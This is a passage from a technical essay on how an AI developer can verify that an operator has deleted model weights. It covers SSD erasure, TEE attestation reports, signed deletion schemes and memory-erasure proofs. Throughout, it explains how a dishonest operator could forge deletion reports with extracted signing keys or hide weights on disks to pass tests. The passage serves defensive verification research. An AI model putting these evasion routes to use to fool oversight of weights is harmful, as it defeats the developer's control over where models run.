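Overwriting is quick on disks too. At 5 GB per second, overwriting a one-terabyte copy of the weights takes 1,000 / 5 = 200 seconds, and overwriting ten copies takes about 33 minutes. But a solid-state drive (SSD) may not write the new data where the old data was.

Flash memory can't replace data in place. The drive has to erase a whole block of cells first, and each block wears out after a limited number of erasures. The drive's controller therefore writes new data to fresh cells, records the new location and leaves the old data where it is until it needs the space. It also spreads writes evenly over the cells, which is called wear levelling. Drives also contain spare cells beyond their advertised capacity, which the computer cannot address. Jetico, a company that sells erasure software, warns that an ordinary overwrite can leave copies of the data in areas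 it doesn't reach.

Suppose the weights occupy 1 TB of a 2 TB drive that has 7% spare capacity. If the operator overwrites the file with zeros, the controller puts the zeros in unused cells, and all of the weights may still be in the flash chips. If the operator then fills the entire drive, the controller has to reuse most of the old cells, but about 140 GB of spare capacity could still contain old data, equal to about a seventh of the model and probably in scattered pieces. Nobody could run the model from those pieces, but the operator couldn't truthfully certify that the weights were gone.

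In *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011) tested how much data survives erasure in practice. They wrote recognisable patterns to drives, applied an erasure method and then read the flash chips directly, bypassing the controller.

- **Overwriting single files** failed with every method they tried. Between 4% and 75% of a file's data remained on the SSDs.
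- **Overwriting the whole drive twice** usually worked, but on one drive about 1% of the data remained after twenty passes.
- **Built-in erase commands** were unreliable. Of twelve drives, eight claimed to support the command. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the team couldn't check the result, and only four of the other seven erased reliably. One drive reported success with all its data intact.

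These drives are now more than fifteen years old, so the percentages aren't a guide to current products. But flash still works the same way, and a false success message is still the hardest failure for a distant developer to notice.

Standards have since changed to reflect this. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026) summarises the three methods in IEEE 2883, a 2022 standard for erasing storage. *Clear* prevents anyone from reading the data through the drive's normal interface. A simple overwrite is normally a form of clear. *Purge* also resists advanced laboratory techniques and may leave the drive usable. *Destruct* ruins the drive, which gives the most certainty but is expensive and creates waste.

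NIST (2025) replaced its guidelines' instructions for each technique, except cryptographic erase, with a recommendation to follow IEEE 2883, specifications from the US National Security Agency or another standard that the organisation has approved. The erasure company Blancco quotes the new edition as preferring purge to clear "when possible". According to BitRaser, the new edition also warns that clearing modern media, including flash, can leave data exposed, and advises against the old practice of overwriting hard disks many times. Jetico lists cryptographic erase and a dedicated sanitize command as suitable purge methods for SSDs.

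For installed weights, only the operator can carry out a purge. The confidential virtual machine has access to a virtual disk, but the physical drives belong to the host, which may keep replicas and snapshots elsewhere. Code in the virtual machine can overwrite the virtual disk without reaching those drives or copies. Chandramouli and colleagues report that IEEE is preparing separate guidance for cloud and virtual storage. Sanitize commands generally apply to a whole drive, so a hospital that keeps patient records on the same drive as the weights has to move the records first.

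This is the main reason to ensure that only ciphertext ever reaches a disk. If the developer has done so, purging the drives is an extra precaution. If plaintext did reach a disk, perhaps because a debugging build had crash dumps switched on, the developer has to identify the drives and persuade the operator to purge or destroy them.

### What a developer can check from a distance

The developer can check most of the preparations for clearing. It can read its own source code to confirm that the image has no swap or crash dumps and encrypts its temporary storage. The attestation report shows that the machine started this image and that the GPU ran approved firmware in confidential mode.

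NVIDIA says that attestation is typically a one-time event at startup. A report from February is therefore evidence that the bank's machine started with code designed to clear the weights, but not that the code cleared them on 1 March. For that, the developer would need a new report signed after the clearing code had run, or a test that makes the machine fill its memory with new data.

| Place | What the developer can check remotely | What it has to trust |
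|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | The processor's type and firmware; that the image ran in a TEE | The processor destroyed the key, and the host ended the virtual machine and didn't just pause it |
| GPU memory | The GPU's firmware and mode at startup | NVIDIA's firmware wiped the memory, and the operator reset every GPU |
| Swap, dumps and caches | The image's code and measurement | No flaw in the software wrote plaintext elsewhere |
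| Physical drives | The operator's logs and certificates | The drive's firmware erased what it reported erasing, and the list of drives is complete |

Logs are weak evidence that the drives were sanitized, since either the operator or the drive's manufacturer could be wrong. According to NIST's announcement, its new guidelines address how to establish trust in a manufacturer's implementation of clear and purge. But in January 2026 Chandramouli and colleagues, who work on these standards, still listed what constitutes "proof" of sanitization as an open question.

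A developer can rely less on the manufacturers by running its own tests. It can buy a server of the same model as the bank's, fill the GPU with a known pattern, end the session in each of the four ways in the table above, and check whether any of the pattern is readable after the next reset. It would need to repeat this for every firmware version it approves. A clean result would show that the reset works on the developer's server, but not that the bank ever reset its own.

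The developer's contract could let a technician visit the site to watch the operator reset the GPUs and take away the drives for destruction. This would be expensive for dozens of sites, but reasonable for a few sites with a very capable model, and for air-gapped sites, where someone may have to visit anyway.

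## Deletion reports signed by the hardware

In attested deletion, code in the TEE erases the data and then requests another attestation report from the processor. The developer receives a signed message that links the deletion to known software, which is stronger evidence than an operator's log.

Besides the measurement, the report can include data from the code in the TEE (up to 64 bytes on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX). The processor copies this data in without checking whether it is true. The statement that the weights are gone has to go here, so the developer can believe it only if it knows, from reading the measured code, that the code never writes the statement before erasing everything.

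### How PKUS erases and reports

*Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* describes PKUS, a system of this kind that researchers at Peking University published in December 2025. It lets the owner of specialist knowledge, such as a set of legal procedures, rent that knowledge out for use with a language model. The owner trains an adapter on its own computers. The operator runs the base model on ordinary GPUs and the adapter in a TEE on the CPU.

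The operator starts every TEE from the same open-source image. Anyone who compiles the published source should get an identical program, and therefore a measurement that matches the published one.

1. Before handing over the adapter, the owner compares the TEE's attestation report with the published measurement. The image contains the erasure routine, so the owner knows in advance that the machine is able to erase the adapter.
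2. To withdraw the adapter, the owner sends a signed revocation request. The TEE checks the signature, so nobody else can start the erasure.
3. The routine writes zeros over every memory region that may contain the adapter, the table of access permissions or intermediate results.
4. The code requests a final attestation report with a revocation marker in it, and sends this to the owner and to any clients the withdrawal affects.
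5. If the owner doesn't receive a valid report with the marker, it concludes that the erasure did not complete.

Step 3 can fail because compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, remove work that appears useless. If the program never reads the memory after writing zeros to it, the compiler may drop the write, and the adapter would survive even though the source code looks correct. PKUS uses compiler barriers, instructions that prevent this optimisation.

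Treating a missing marker as a failure is the cautious choice, but it is likely to cause false alarms. If a power cut stops the machine before step 4, the adapter is gone but no report arrives. The owner also receives no report if the operator blocks the network while the adapter is still in memory. The erasing code can reduce false alarms by continuing to run after it wipes the adapter and sending a new report whenever the owner asks, until the owner confirms receipt.

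A developer that uses this protocol for weights should also put more than the word "erased" in the marker. Otherwise an operator could present one machine's deletion report as another's, or reuse an old report after reinstalling the model. Suppose the developer withdraws the bank's copy on 1 March and sends a fresh nonce with its request. The code could compute

marker = hash("erased" ‖ nonce ‖ lease number ‖ key identifier)

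and place the result in the report. The developer knows all four inputs, so it can compute the same value and compare. A match ties the report to this request, this machine's lease and this data key.

### What the PKUS tests covered

The researchers ran GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B on three public datasets to measure accuracy and speed. They also evaluated the size of the adapters, the combination of several owners' adapters, and security. The security evaluation is a written comparison with cryptographic methods and has no experiments. The researchers state that PKUS "securely erases the adapter in seconds", but they report no timing for the erasure and no search of the memory afterwards. The deletion protocol is a reasonable design, but nobody has shown that it works.

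The test server's processor, an AMD EPYC 7302, is older than SEV-SNP, the AMD technology that lets code inside a virtual machine request a signed report containing data of its choice. Step 4 of the protocol needs such a report, and the prototype probably couldn't have produced one in the form the design describes.

The erasure would be fairly simple to test. The researchers could load an adapter with a recognisable pattern, run the routine, and have a debugging version of the image search all 16 GB of the virtual machine's memory for the pattern before the machine shuts down. They could repeat the test while the machine is busy answering requests, when copies are most likely to be in unexpected places.

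### From an adapter to a whole model

The adapters in these tests have between 0.9 and 2.1 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the largest takes up about 4 MB. A trillion-parameter model has about 480,000 times as many weights and needs many GPUs, but PKUS erases only CPU memory. PKUS also leaves the base model unprotected on the operator's GPUs. That is acceptable if the base model is public, but a developer of a closed model needs to withdraw the base model itself.

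To extend the protocol, the developer's code would have to stop the model, make every GPU overwrite its memory, wipe the CPU's copies of the weights and only then request the final report. The code would also have to check for itself that the GPU memory is clear, because a GPU's attestation report doesn't describe its memory and the host might be able to alter the signal that scrubbing has finished.

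The code could instead overwrite the memory with random numbers and read back a sample of addresses that it chooses afterwards. If 1% of the memory still holds old data, the chance that 1,000 random reads all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. This check would catch a GPU that skipped a large region, but it could easily miss a few surviving kilobytes. Missing a few kilobytes of a trillion-parameter model is tolerable because they are useless alone, but missing the 32-byte data key is not, so the code has to deliberately overwrite every place the key has been.

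A deletion report can cover what the code overwrote, but not whether the processor discarded its memory key or the GPUs reset. Those steps happen only after the machine ends, when no code is left in the TEE to request a report.

### A signature that exposes a failed deletion

*Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* (Hao, Clarke and Zorzo, 2014) proposes a scheme for users who have a security chip but can't inspect its software. Most deletion programs report only success or failure, and the user has to trust the result. This scheme lets the user check that the chip encrypted the data properly, and it makes the chip sign a statement when it deletes a key. If the key ever reappears, the statement is evidence against the chip's maker.

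The calculations use points on an elliptic curve, with a public starting point *G* of prime order *n*. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible. Each chip creates a signing key in the factory, and the chip's maker publishes the matching public key.

**Key generation.** The chip picks a random private key *d* between 1 and *n* − 1 and returns the public key *P* = *d*·*G*.

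**Encryption.** For each file, the chip picks a random number *u* and computes *Q* = *u*·*G* and a shared secret *Z* = *u*·*P*. Since *u*·*P* = *u*·*d*·*G* = *d*·*Q*, the chip can forget *u* and still recompute *Z* from *d* and *Q*. It derives three keys by hashing *Z* with different labels:

*k*enc = hash(*Z* ‖ 01), *k*mac = hash(*Z* ‖ 10), *k*c = hash(*Z* ‖ 11)

The chip encrypts the file with *k*enc and uses *k*mac to detect changes. It uses the third key, *k*c, only to confirm later that it has the right *Z*. The user stores *Q*, hash(*k*c) and the encrypted file.

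**Audit.** The user sends *Q* and hash(*k*c) back to the chip. If they match, the chip returns *Z* with a proof that it computed *Z* from the same *d* that produced *P*. To make the proof, the chip picks a random *s* and computes *A* = *s*·*G* and *B* = *s*·*Q*. It hashes the public values to get a number *c*, and computes *t* = *s* + *c*·*d* (mod *n*). The user accepts if

*t*·*G* = *A* + *c*·*P* and *t*·*Q* = *B* + *c*·*Z*

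Both equations hold if *Z* = *d*·*Q*, because *t*·*Q* = *s*·*Q* + *c*·*d*·*Q*. A chip that returns a false *Z* has almost no chance of passing, and the proof reveals nothing about *d*. The user derives *k*enc and *k*mac from *Z* and checks every byte of the encrypted file.

**Deletion.** The chip overwrites *d* and returns Sig("Delete", *P*), signed with its factory key.

The audit guards against a hidden copy of the key. Hao and colleagues describe a chip that secretly compresses a file before encrypting it and uses the space saved to store the file's key, encrypted for an intelligence agency. The encrypted file has the normal length and decrypts correctly, so an ordinary test would not reveal the copy. Deleting *d* would not affect the agency's copy.

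The signature can't prove that the deletion succeeded, since a chip that kept *d* could sign the same statement. But if someone later publishes *d*, anyone can detect the failure by checking that *d*·*G* = *P* and that the chip had signed for the deletion of *P*. The user can then claim compensation from the maker under a service agreement.

A user could abuse this by breaking into the chip, copying *d*, ordering the deletion and claiming the money. The user could also extract the chip's signing key and forge the statement. In every case the evidence shows that someone broke the chip's protection, but it doesn't distinguish this abuse from a genuine failure. Hao and colleagues note that this affects how much compensation the maker can afford to promise, and leave the amount to later research.

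They built the scheme on a smart card with a 5 MHz processor, and averaged the times over thirty runs.

| Operation | Work on the card | Communication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate a key | 782 ms | 53 ms | 835 ms |
| Audit one encryption | 10,594 ms | 165 ms | 10,759 ms |
| Delete a key and sign | 674 ms | 56 ms | 730 ms |

The audit is slow mainly because the card had no hardware support for multiplying two large numbers, and one such multiplication took 9,094 ms. The researchers expect a high-performance security module to run the scheme several hundred times faster. The card took about two seconds to decrypt 1 KB. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 60 years, so a developer would use such a chip only for keys.

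The scheme is well suited to one part of a withdrawal, deleting the wrapping keys. The developer's own key management service could keep each site's wrapping key in a chip like this. When the bank's contract ends, the chip would delete the bank's key, and the signature would go into the developer's certificate. A normal deletion log doesn't commit the chip's maker to anything.

Hao and colleagues' scheme suits an operator's site poorly because they assume that the user wants the data deleted. They exclude users who keep a plaintext backup, which defeats every deletion method that relies on encryption, but at an operator's site the developer worries about that kind of user. The chip returns plaintext to anyone allowed to call its decryption function. Each audit also reveals the keys to the file it checks, so an operator could get all the keys it needed by auditing every file before the deletion.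 A developer should therefore keep the audit function for itself and run it only on test files.

*Accelerating Secure and Verifiable Data Deletion in Cloud Storage* (Li and Ni, 2023) describes SevDel, a system that keeps each file's key in its own SGX enclave and deletes the key by destroying the enclave. This produces no signed deletion report. Instead, the storage provider pays a deposit into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically. If the owner can show that it has the encrypted version of its file, which only the provider should have, the contract pays the owner part of the deposit.

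The operator pays the penalty only if the owner discovers a leak. An operator that secretly kept a copy of the weights and never published it would lose nothing. Leaking the plaintext wouldn't trigger the payment either, because the owner already has the plaintext and can't use it as proof. Li and Ni also assume a rational provider that generally keeps its agreements. A deposit may be a useful addition to a contract with a bank, but it would have to exceed what the bank could gain from the model.

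### What a valid deletion report proves

If the hardware is sound, a report from the bank with a valid signature, the expected measurement and the correct marker proves that a TEE instance started from the developer's image and that software in that instance requested a report containing the marker. The developer infers that the erasure routine ran, because nothing else in the approved code produces the marker.

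That conclusion fails if an attacker takes control of the virtual machine after it starts. The measurement still matches because it records only the starting state, and software with full control of the machine can request a report from the processor containing any data. The attacker could skip the erasure and simply request a report containing the marker. The developer can make this harder by removing everything the model doesn't need from the image, such as remote login and package installers.

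Settings can also change what the code does without changing the measurement. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that an outside audit of WhatsApp's confidential AI design stressed this weakness. If environment variables or start-up options affect the software's behaviour, the measurement has to include them. For example, an operator might be able to use an unmeasured option to store converted weights outside the default folder, which is the only one the erasure routine clears. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, avoids this problem by including its configuration file in what the hardware measures.

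Even a correct report from an uncompromised machine describes only that machine.

| What can survive a valid report | Why the report doesn't reveal it | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in another instance that received the same key | Each TEE can see only its own memory | Demand a report from every instance on the custody record |
| An earlier snapshot or backup | The routine can't reach storage that the operator copied | Never store plaintext or a sealed data key on disk |
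| Plaintext that left the TEE earlier | The report describes an action on the day of deletion | Limit what the image can send out, and review its code |
| Data that the erasure code missed | The code reports what it tried to do | Test the routine by searching memory for known patterns |

The row about other instances matters most in ordinary use. Gloria Z points out that the host software can start a second confidential virtual machine beside the one an auditor checks, and that neither can detect the other. An operator with four servers could send a truthful deletion report from one and keep running the model on the other three. The developer needs to know how many instances received the key to know how many reports to expect.

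PKUS shows how data can leave a TEE without a break-in. In each layer it modifies, an adapter receives a list of numbers *x* from the GPU and returns Δ*W*·*x*, where Δ*W* is the adapter's change to that layer. The operator controls the GPU, so it can see *x* and, when only one adapter is in use, the answer. Because this function is linear and a layer of GPT-2 Large has 1,280 inputs, 1,280 independent pairs of inputs and answers are in principle enough to work out Δ*W* exactly. An operator could reconstruct the adapter this way during normal service, and the deletion report would still be accurate. Running the whole model inside the protected boundary, as NVIDIA's design does, avoids this leak.

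### Forged reports

An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge deletion reports as well as key requests. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a new key could in principle do the same without a chip. A manufacturer, or a government able to compel one, could therefore issue a deletion report for a machine that never existed.

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could obtain its attestation signing keys. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD also considers them out of scope for SEV-SNP and doesn't plan to provide mitigations. The outlet added that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.

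After the researchers produced fake reports signed with a genuine Intel key, Intel updated its revocation lists, and a verifier with the new list should reject those reports. Intel noted that the researchers' own sample verification tool would still accept them because it used a stored copy of the old list. But an operator that extracted a key from its own server would have no reason to publish it, so Intel wouldn't know to revoke it.

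Intel treats software attacks differently. In 2026, researchers reported that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from confidential virtual machines. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that developers could prevent this by following its guidance for software inside the TEE. A developer can apply that guidance to its image before installing the model, but no change to the image can protect against attacks that Intel and AMD chose not to design against.

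Suppose the bank has the signing key of its own registered server. The developer sends its deletion request with a fresh nonce. The bank writes a report with the expected measurement and the correct marker, signs it with the key and returns it. The signature is valid, the certificates lead back to the manufacturer, the nonce is fresh and the processor is on the developer's list. The developer would file the report as proof of erasure while the bank still had the weights.

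The bank gains very little from a false deletion report if its only copy is in a machine that still runs the approved code, because the machine stops when its lease ends. The danger is much greater if the bank has the data key outside a TEE, which it could have obtained by forging an earlier attestation report. The false deletion report then hides a copy that the bank can keep using after the lease ends. A developer should therefore treat forged deletion reports and forged key requests as one problem, and any doubt about a site's hardware applies to both.

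A leaked signing key also weakens old evidence. If the developer learns in 2028 that the bank server's key has leaked, it can't easily tell whether the leak happened before or after the deletion report of 1 March. Recording when each report arrived helps a little, since nobody can add a forged report to the file later, but not if the bank already had the key when it sent the report.

### TEEs and the owner of the hardware

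One argument for relying on TEEs anyway is that a developer's likely adversary is less capable than a state. Gloria Z, in a post written as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes a dishonest company that wants to save money from a state that wants to evade a treaty. The state may have large intelligence services, influence over chip makers and access to the buildings in advance. A hospital at the end of a contract has none of these, and it would risk its reputation and a lawsuit by attacking its own servers.

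She also argues that a long list of known attacks doesn't show that the approach is hopeless, because all complex systems have flaws and manufacturers can correct many of them. Companies such as Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs to keep customers' data private, which gives chip makers a commercial reason to improve them. TEEs are available now, while hardware made specifically for verification could take years.

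In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) explain why a credible promise to delete information is valuable. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once the buyer has seen it, they no longer need to pay. If the buyer's software examines the information inside a TEE that deletes it unless the buyer pays, both sides can trade. The same arrangement would let a hospital try a model for a month before signing a contract. Schlegel and Sun rely on TEEs because software could otherwise keep hidden copies. Their claim that nobody can recover the deleted information is too strong for a TEE on the buyer's premises, although they acknowledge side-channel attacks.

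Cryptography could in theory remove the need for deletion by letting the operator compute on weights that stay encrypted throughout. The PKUS paper compares its system with two such methods on GPT-2 Large. In the fastest of the three tasks, one request took 9.9 seconds with PKUS, about 1,535 seconds with a method that splits the computation between several parties, and about 4,939 seconds with one that computes directly on encrypted data. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as a trillion-parameter model, so these methods aren't yet realistic substitutes for TEEs.

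O'Gara and colleagues caution that chip security has historically protected users against attackers, whereas using it to enforce rules requires protection against the users themselves. They add that using trusted execution environments for this purpose would make them more attractive targets, and that some hardware attacks are getting easier as equipment such as scanning electron microscopes becomes cheaper.

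On this view, the decisive problem is that Intel and AMD do not defend against physical access. Excluding it is reasonable for a cloud data centre with guards and locked cages, where the customer fears a rogue administrator more than the building's owner. But an operator with the model on its own premises controls the guards, the cages and the servers, so it can give itself physical access.

Both arguments are sound, and which one should prevail depends mostly on who the operator is and what the weights are worth. For a commercial model at a hospital, an attested deletion report gives good protection against mistakes, careless administrators and staff who have full software access but cannot attack the hardware. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, installed at a site that a hostile state could control, the report should be treated as weak evidence of deletion. Placing the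 servers with an independent data centre gives an intermediate level of assurance, because the operator and the data centre would have to cooperate to forge a report.

O'Gara and colleagues list ways to strengthen the hardware. A server could sit in an enclosure that deletes the keys when it detects an intrusion, as some commercial security modules already do. Another design derives a key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so that opening it destroys the key. The sensors may need a battery so that an attacker can't disable them by cutting the power. These measures are difficult to apply to AI servers, which produce a lot of heat and need maintenance, and even rare false alarms would be disruptive across thousands of chips. The researchers say nobody has tested the existing techniques extensively on high-performance AI chips.

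Gloria Z suggests spreading the trust over more keys, so that a forger would need several. A second signature adds protection only if an attacker who has broken the CPU can't obtain it too. Requiring signatures from both the CPU and the GPUs may not meet this condition, even though different companies often make them. SecurityWeek quotes the 2025 researchers as saying that their attack also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which uses the confidential virtual machine on the CPU as its trust anchor.

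## Erasure proofs that do not need trusted hardware

An operator who has extracted a chip's signing key can forge the hardware's signed deletion report. Proofs of secure erasure avoid this weakness because they don't rely on a secret inside the device. The developer, acting as verifier, has the device fill its memory with new data, then asks a question that the device can answer only if it still has all of that data. If the new data is as large as the memory, storing it leaves no room for the weights.

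Perito and Tsudik introduced the method in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), for cheap sensors without security chips. Because malware on a sensor can falsify reports of what is in memory, they chose to overwrite all of the memory instead of searching for the malware. A developer likewise can't trust what an operator's server reports about its storage.

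### Filling the memory with random data

In the simplest version, the verifier sends *n* random bits to a device with *n* bits of writable memory. The device overwrites all of that memory with the random bits and then sends them back. A small program in read-only memory receives and sends the bits.

Suppose a dishonest device keeps *y* bits of its old contents. It has *n* − *y* bits left for the random data, so its memory can be in at most 2ⁿ⁻ʸ states, and each state leads to one answer. The verifier chose one of 2ⁿ possible messages, so the device can answer correctly for at most one in 2ʸ of them. A device that keeps 16 old bytes passes with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. This bound requires no cryptographic assumption and holds however fast the device computes.

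*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) formalizes this idea. Under its definition, a protocol achieves secure erasure if, at some point in every successful run, the verifier and the device both store the same value, which is as large as the device's writable memory.

Sending the data back doubles the traffic. The device could return a hash instead, but a dishonest device could compute the hash as the data arrives and discard each piece. Perito and Tsudik's device returns a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that depends on a key. The key is the last 128 or more bits of the random data to arrive, so the device can't start the calculation until it has stored the rest.

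The device can also save work by computing the MAC over a random sample of blocks. Perito and Tsudik consider a sensor with 5,120 blocks of 128 bytes, of which the device checks 512. If the device has failed to store 1% of the blocks, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or about 99.4%. (They print 99.94%, which doesn't match their own formula.)

Husain, Ko and colleagues (2012), in *Almost Universal Hash Families are also Storage Enforcing*, show that much simpler checksums are enough. One example treats the data as a list of numbers *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. After sending the data, the verifier picks a random number *a*, and the device returns

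*x*₀ + *x*₁*a* + *x*₂*a*² + …

calculated in a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements. Two different lists of *k* numbers give the same result for at most *k* − 1 choices of *a*. If ε is the largest chance that two lists agree, a device that answers correctly with a probability of at least √ε must be storing almost as many bits as the random data contains. For 1.1 TB of data in 128-bit numbers, √ε is about 1 in 70 trillion.

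Perito and Tsudik tried their protocol on a MicaZ wireless sensor with 644 KB of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, because the radio sent only about 11,000 bytes per second. Computing the MAC took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the MAC function.

The device also needs some working memory for the calculation, and the random data can't occupy that memory. The simplest program used 200 bytes, which is far too little for a model but enough for a data key. Perito and Tsudik suggest including the working memory in the checksum, since an honest device's working memory depends only on what the verifier sent. A dishonest operator could still write a more compact program and hide the key in the space it saves. A developer should therefore use these proofs to look for plaintext weights and rely on other methods for keys.

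### Replacing the random data with a seed

*One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2010) describes a way to avoid sending so much data, using hash functions that a device can compute with a certain amount of storage but not with slightly less. The verifier sends a short random seed, and a correct result shows that the device used nearly all its memory.

Functions of this kind start from a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The device calculates a label for each point by hashing the labels of the points that lead to it:

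label(*v*) = hash(*v* ‖ label(*v*₁) ‖ … ‖ label(*v*ᵈ))

The shape of the graph determines how much memory this takes. In a simple chain, the device needs only the latest label and can erase the rest. In a pyramid, each label above the bottom row depends on the two below it, and computing the top label requires keeping about *k* labels in memory at once, where *k* is the number of points in the bottom row. Researchers prove such results with a pebble game, in which a pebble on a point means that its label is in memory. A player may put a pebble on a point only if all the points leading to it have one, and the goal is to reach the final point with as few pebbles as possible.

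A pyramid with *k* points at the bottom has about *k*²/2 points in total, so the work grows with the square of the memory. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the same quadratic growth for the erasure protocol that Dziembowski and colleagues built on this idea. This hardly matters on a sensor with a few kilobytes of memory. But using a pyramid to fill 1.1 TB of GPU memory with 32-byte labels would take about 6 × 10²⁰ hashes, or about 250 years on eight GPUs that each compute ten billion hashes per second.

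Karvelas and Kiayias published a much faster version in 2014, but Gil-Pons and colleagues report that it provably erases only 1/32 of the memory. A server could pass that test while keeping almost all of a model.

A device with the seed can also, in principle, recalculate any label it has thrown away, a weakness that random data avoids because it can't be compressed. The security of these protocols therefore depends on the hash function behaving like a random one, and often on a time limit for the answers.

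### Help from outside the device

All the schemes so far assume that the device gets no outside help during the test. Otherwise, it can send the random data or the seed to a second machine, keep its old contents and still pass the test by returning the second machine's answer. Faster hashing or longer messages don't prevent this.

Perito and Tsudik suggested enforcing this isolation by jamming every other radio signal near the sensor. Trujillo-Rasua objects that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal on some radio bands. He replaces isolation with a weaker assumption, that the helper is at least some minimum distance from the verifier. Within his model, a secure protocol exists if and only if that minimum is above zero. He leaves open how likely a dishonest device is to pass the test.

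Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, answer this with a more precise definition. The device has *m* blocks of *w* bits each, and the verifier asks *r* questions, each with a time limit Δ. Security is a game between the verifier and two attackers, the device and a distant helper:

1. The verifier picks the random data or the seed and sends it.
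2. Before each question, the helper puts up to *M* bits of its choice into the device's memory. It has unlimited storage and computing power, and knows everything the verifier has sent so far.
3. The verifier asks for a randomly chosen block. The device has to answer from those *M* bits, using fewer than a set number of hash calculations. The helper can't act until the device has answered.
4. The attackers win if every answer is correct.

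The protocol is good if the attackers rarely win when *M* is smaller than the full memory, *m*·*w*.

The third step contains the relaxed assumption, which is that the device can talk to the helper throughout the test, but a question can't travel to the helper and back within Δ. If signals travel at speed *c*, a round trip to a helper at distance *d* takes at least 2*d*/*c*, so the limit excludes every helper farther away than *c*Δ/2. At the speed of light, that distance is 150 km for a limit of one millisecond and 150 metres for a limit of one microsecond. Contactless payment cards already use timed exchanges of this kind to detect relayed transactions.

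Bursuc and colleagues prove their result for three protocols. The first sends random data and asks for random blocks of it. The other two start from a seed and use graphs designed so that missing labels are slow to replace. If the device stores only *s* of the *m* labels the verifier may ask for, then at least *m* − *s* of them are at the end of a long chain of hashes that the device has to compute one after another. If the chain is too long for the time limit, the device can't answer those questions, and it passes one round with a probability of at most *s*/*m*. Over *r* rounds, an attacker that stores and computes only valid labels therefore succeeds with a probability of at most

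(*M* / (*m*·*w*))ʳ + 2⁻ʷ

apart from rounding. In their example, the verifier wants to detect 6 KB of malware on a device with 100 KB of memory. An attacker who keeps the malware has 94% of the memory left for labels, and 0.94¹¹² is about 0.001, so 112 rounds reduce its chance of success to one in a thousand.

### Tests on microcontrollers

Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven of these protocols on real devices, in what they describe as the first empirical analysis of its kind. They used three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, which are small computers on a chip. The F5529 runs at 25 MHz and has no cryptographic hardware. The FR5994 runs at 16 MHz and has hardware that speeds up AES encryption. The CC2652 runs at 48 MHz and has hardware that speeds up both AES and the SHA-256 hash function. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier over Bluetooth. The table gives total run times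 with the fastest hash function for each device.

| Protocol | Share of memory it erases | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random data, one MAC (2010) | All, without a formal proof | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s |
| Later variant of the same idea (2015) | All, without a formal proof | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.3 s |
| Seed, quadratic work (2011) | All | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |
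| Seed, faster graph (2014) | 1/32 | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s |
| Random data, timed questions (2024) | 90% | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Seed, timed questions (2024) | 90% | 31.1 s | 13.3 s | 8.7 s |
| Seed, timed questions, lighter graph (2024) | 90% | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |

Only the last three resist a distant helper. Their 90% figure comes from asking 71 questions, which gives a dishonest device a one in a thousand chance of passing. According to the paper, reaching 99% would take hundreds of questions, which is inefficient over Bluetooth.

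No protocol was best in every case. The quadratic protocol scales worst in theory, but it did well because the memories were small. Sending random data was fast on the two slower chips and slow on the CC2652, whose more complex Bluetooth software delayed every message. The researchers conclude that the protocols are practical on such devices, although securely erasing a slow one's entire memory could take several minutes.

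These figures measure speed. To keep the comparison simple, the researchers erased only a fixed-size array in each chip's memory rather than the whole memory. They say a real installation would need code written for each device.

### A server with eight GPUs

The same idea looks feasible on an AI server on paper. Suppose the server has eight GPUs with 141 GB of memory each, 2 TB of host memory and 30 TB of disks. A verifier with a 100 Gbit/s link can send 12.5 GB per second.

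| Storage | Size | Time to fill with random data |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 1,128 GB | About 90 seconds |
| Host memory | 2 TB | 160 seconds |
| Disks | 30 TB | 40 minutes |

The total is about 44 minutes, plus the time to compute the checksum. Over a 1 Gbit/s connection it would take about three days, so the verifier should be a small machine that the developer brings to the site and connects directly to the server.

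The test has to include the disks, even though they take up more than 90% of the time. 30 TB of disks can hold thirty copies of a one-terabyte model. If the test left them out, the operator could copy the weights to disk beforehand, let the GPUs and host memory fill with random data, pass, and load the weights back within minutes.

The operator could keep the weights in GPU memory, write the random data meant for the GPUs to disk, and read it back to compute the checksum. A test that leaves out the disks therefore can't prove that GPU memory was erased, unless a time limit rules out disk reads. Testing the memory first and the disks second also fails, because the operator can move the weights to whichever part the verifier isn't testing. The verifier has to fill all memory and disks with random data before it requests any checksum. Even then, the test doesn't cover the spare flash cells inside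 the drives.

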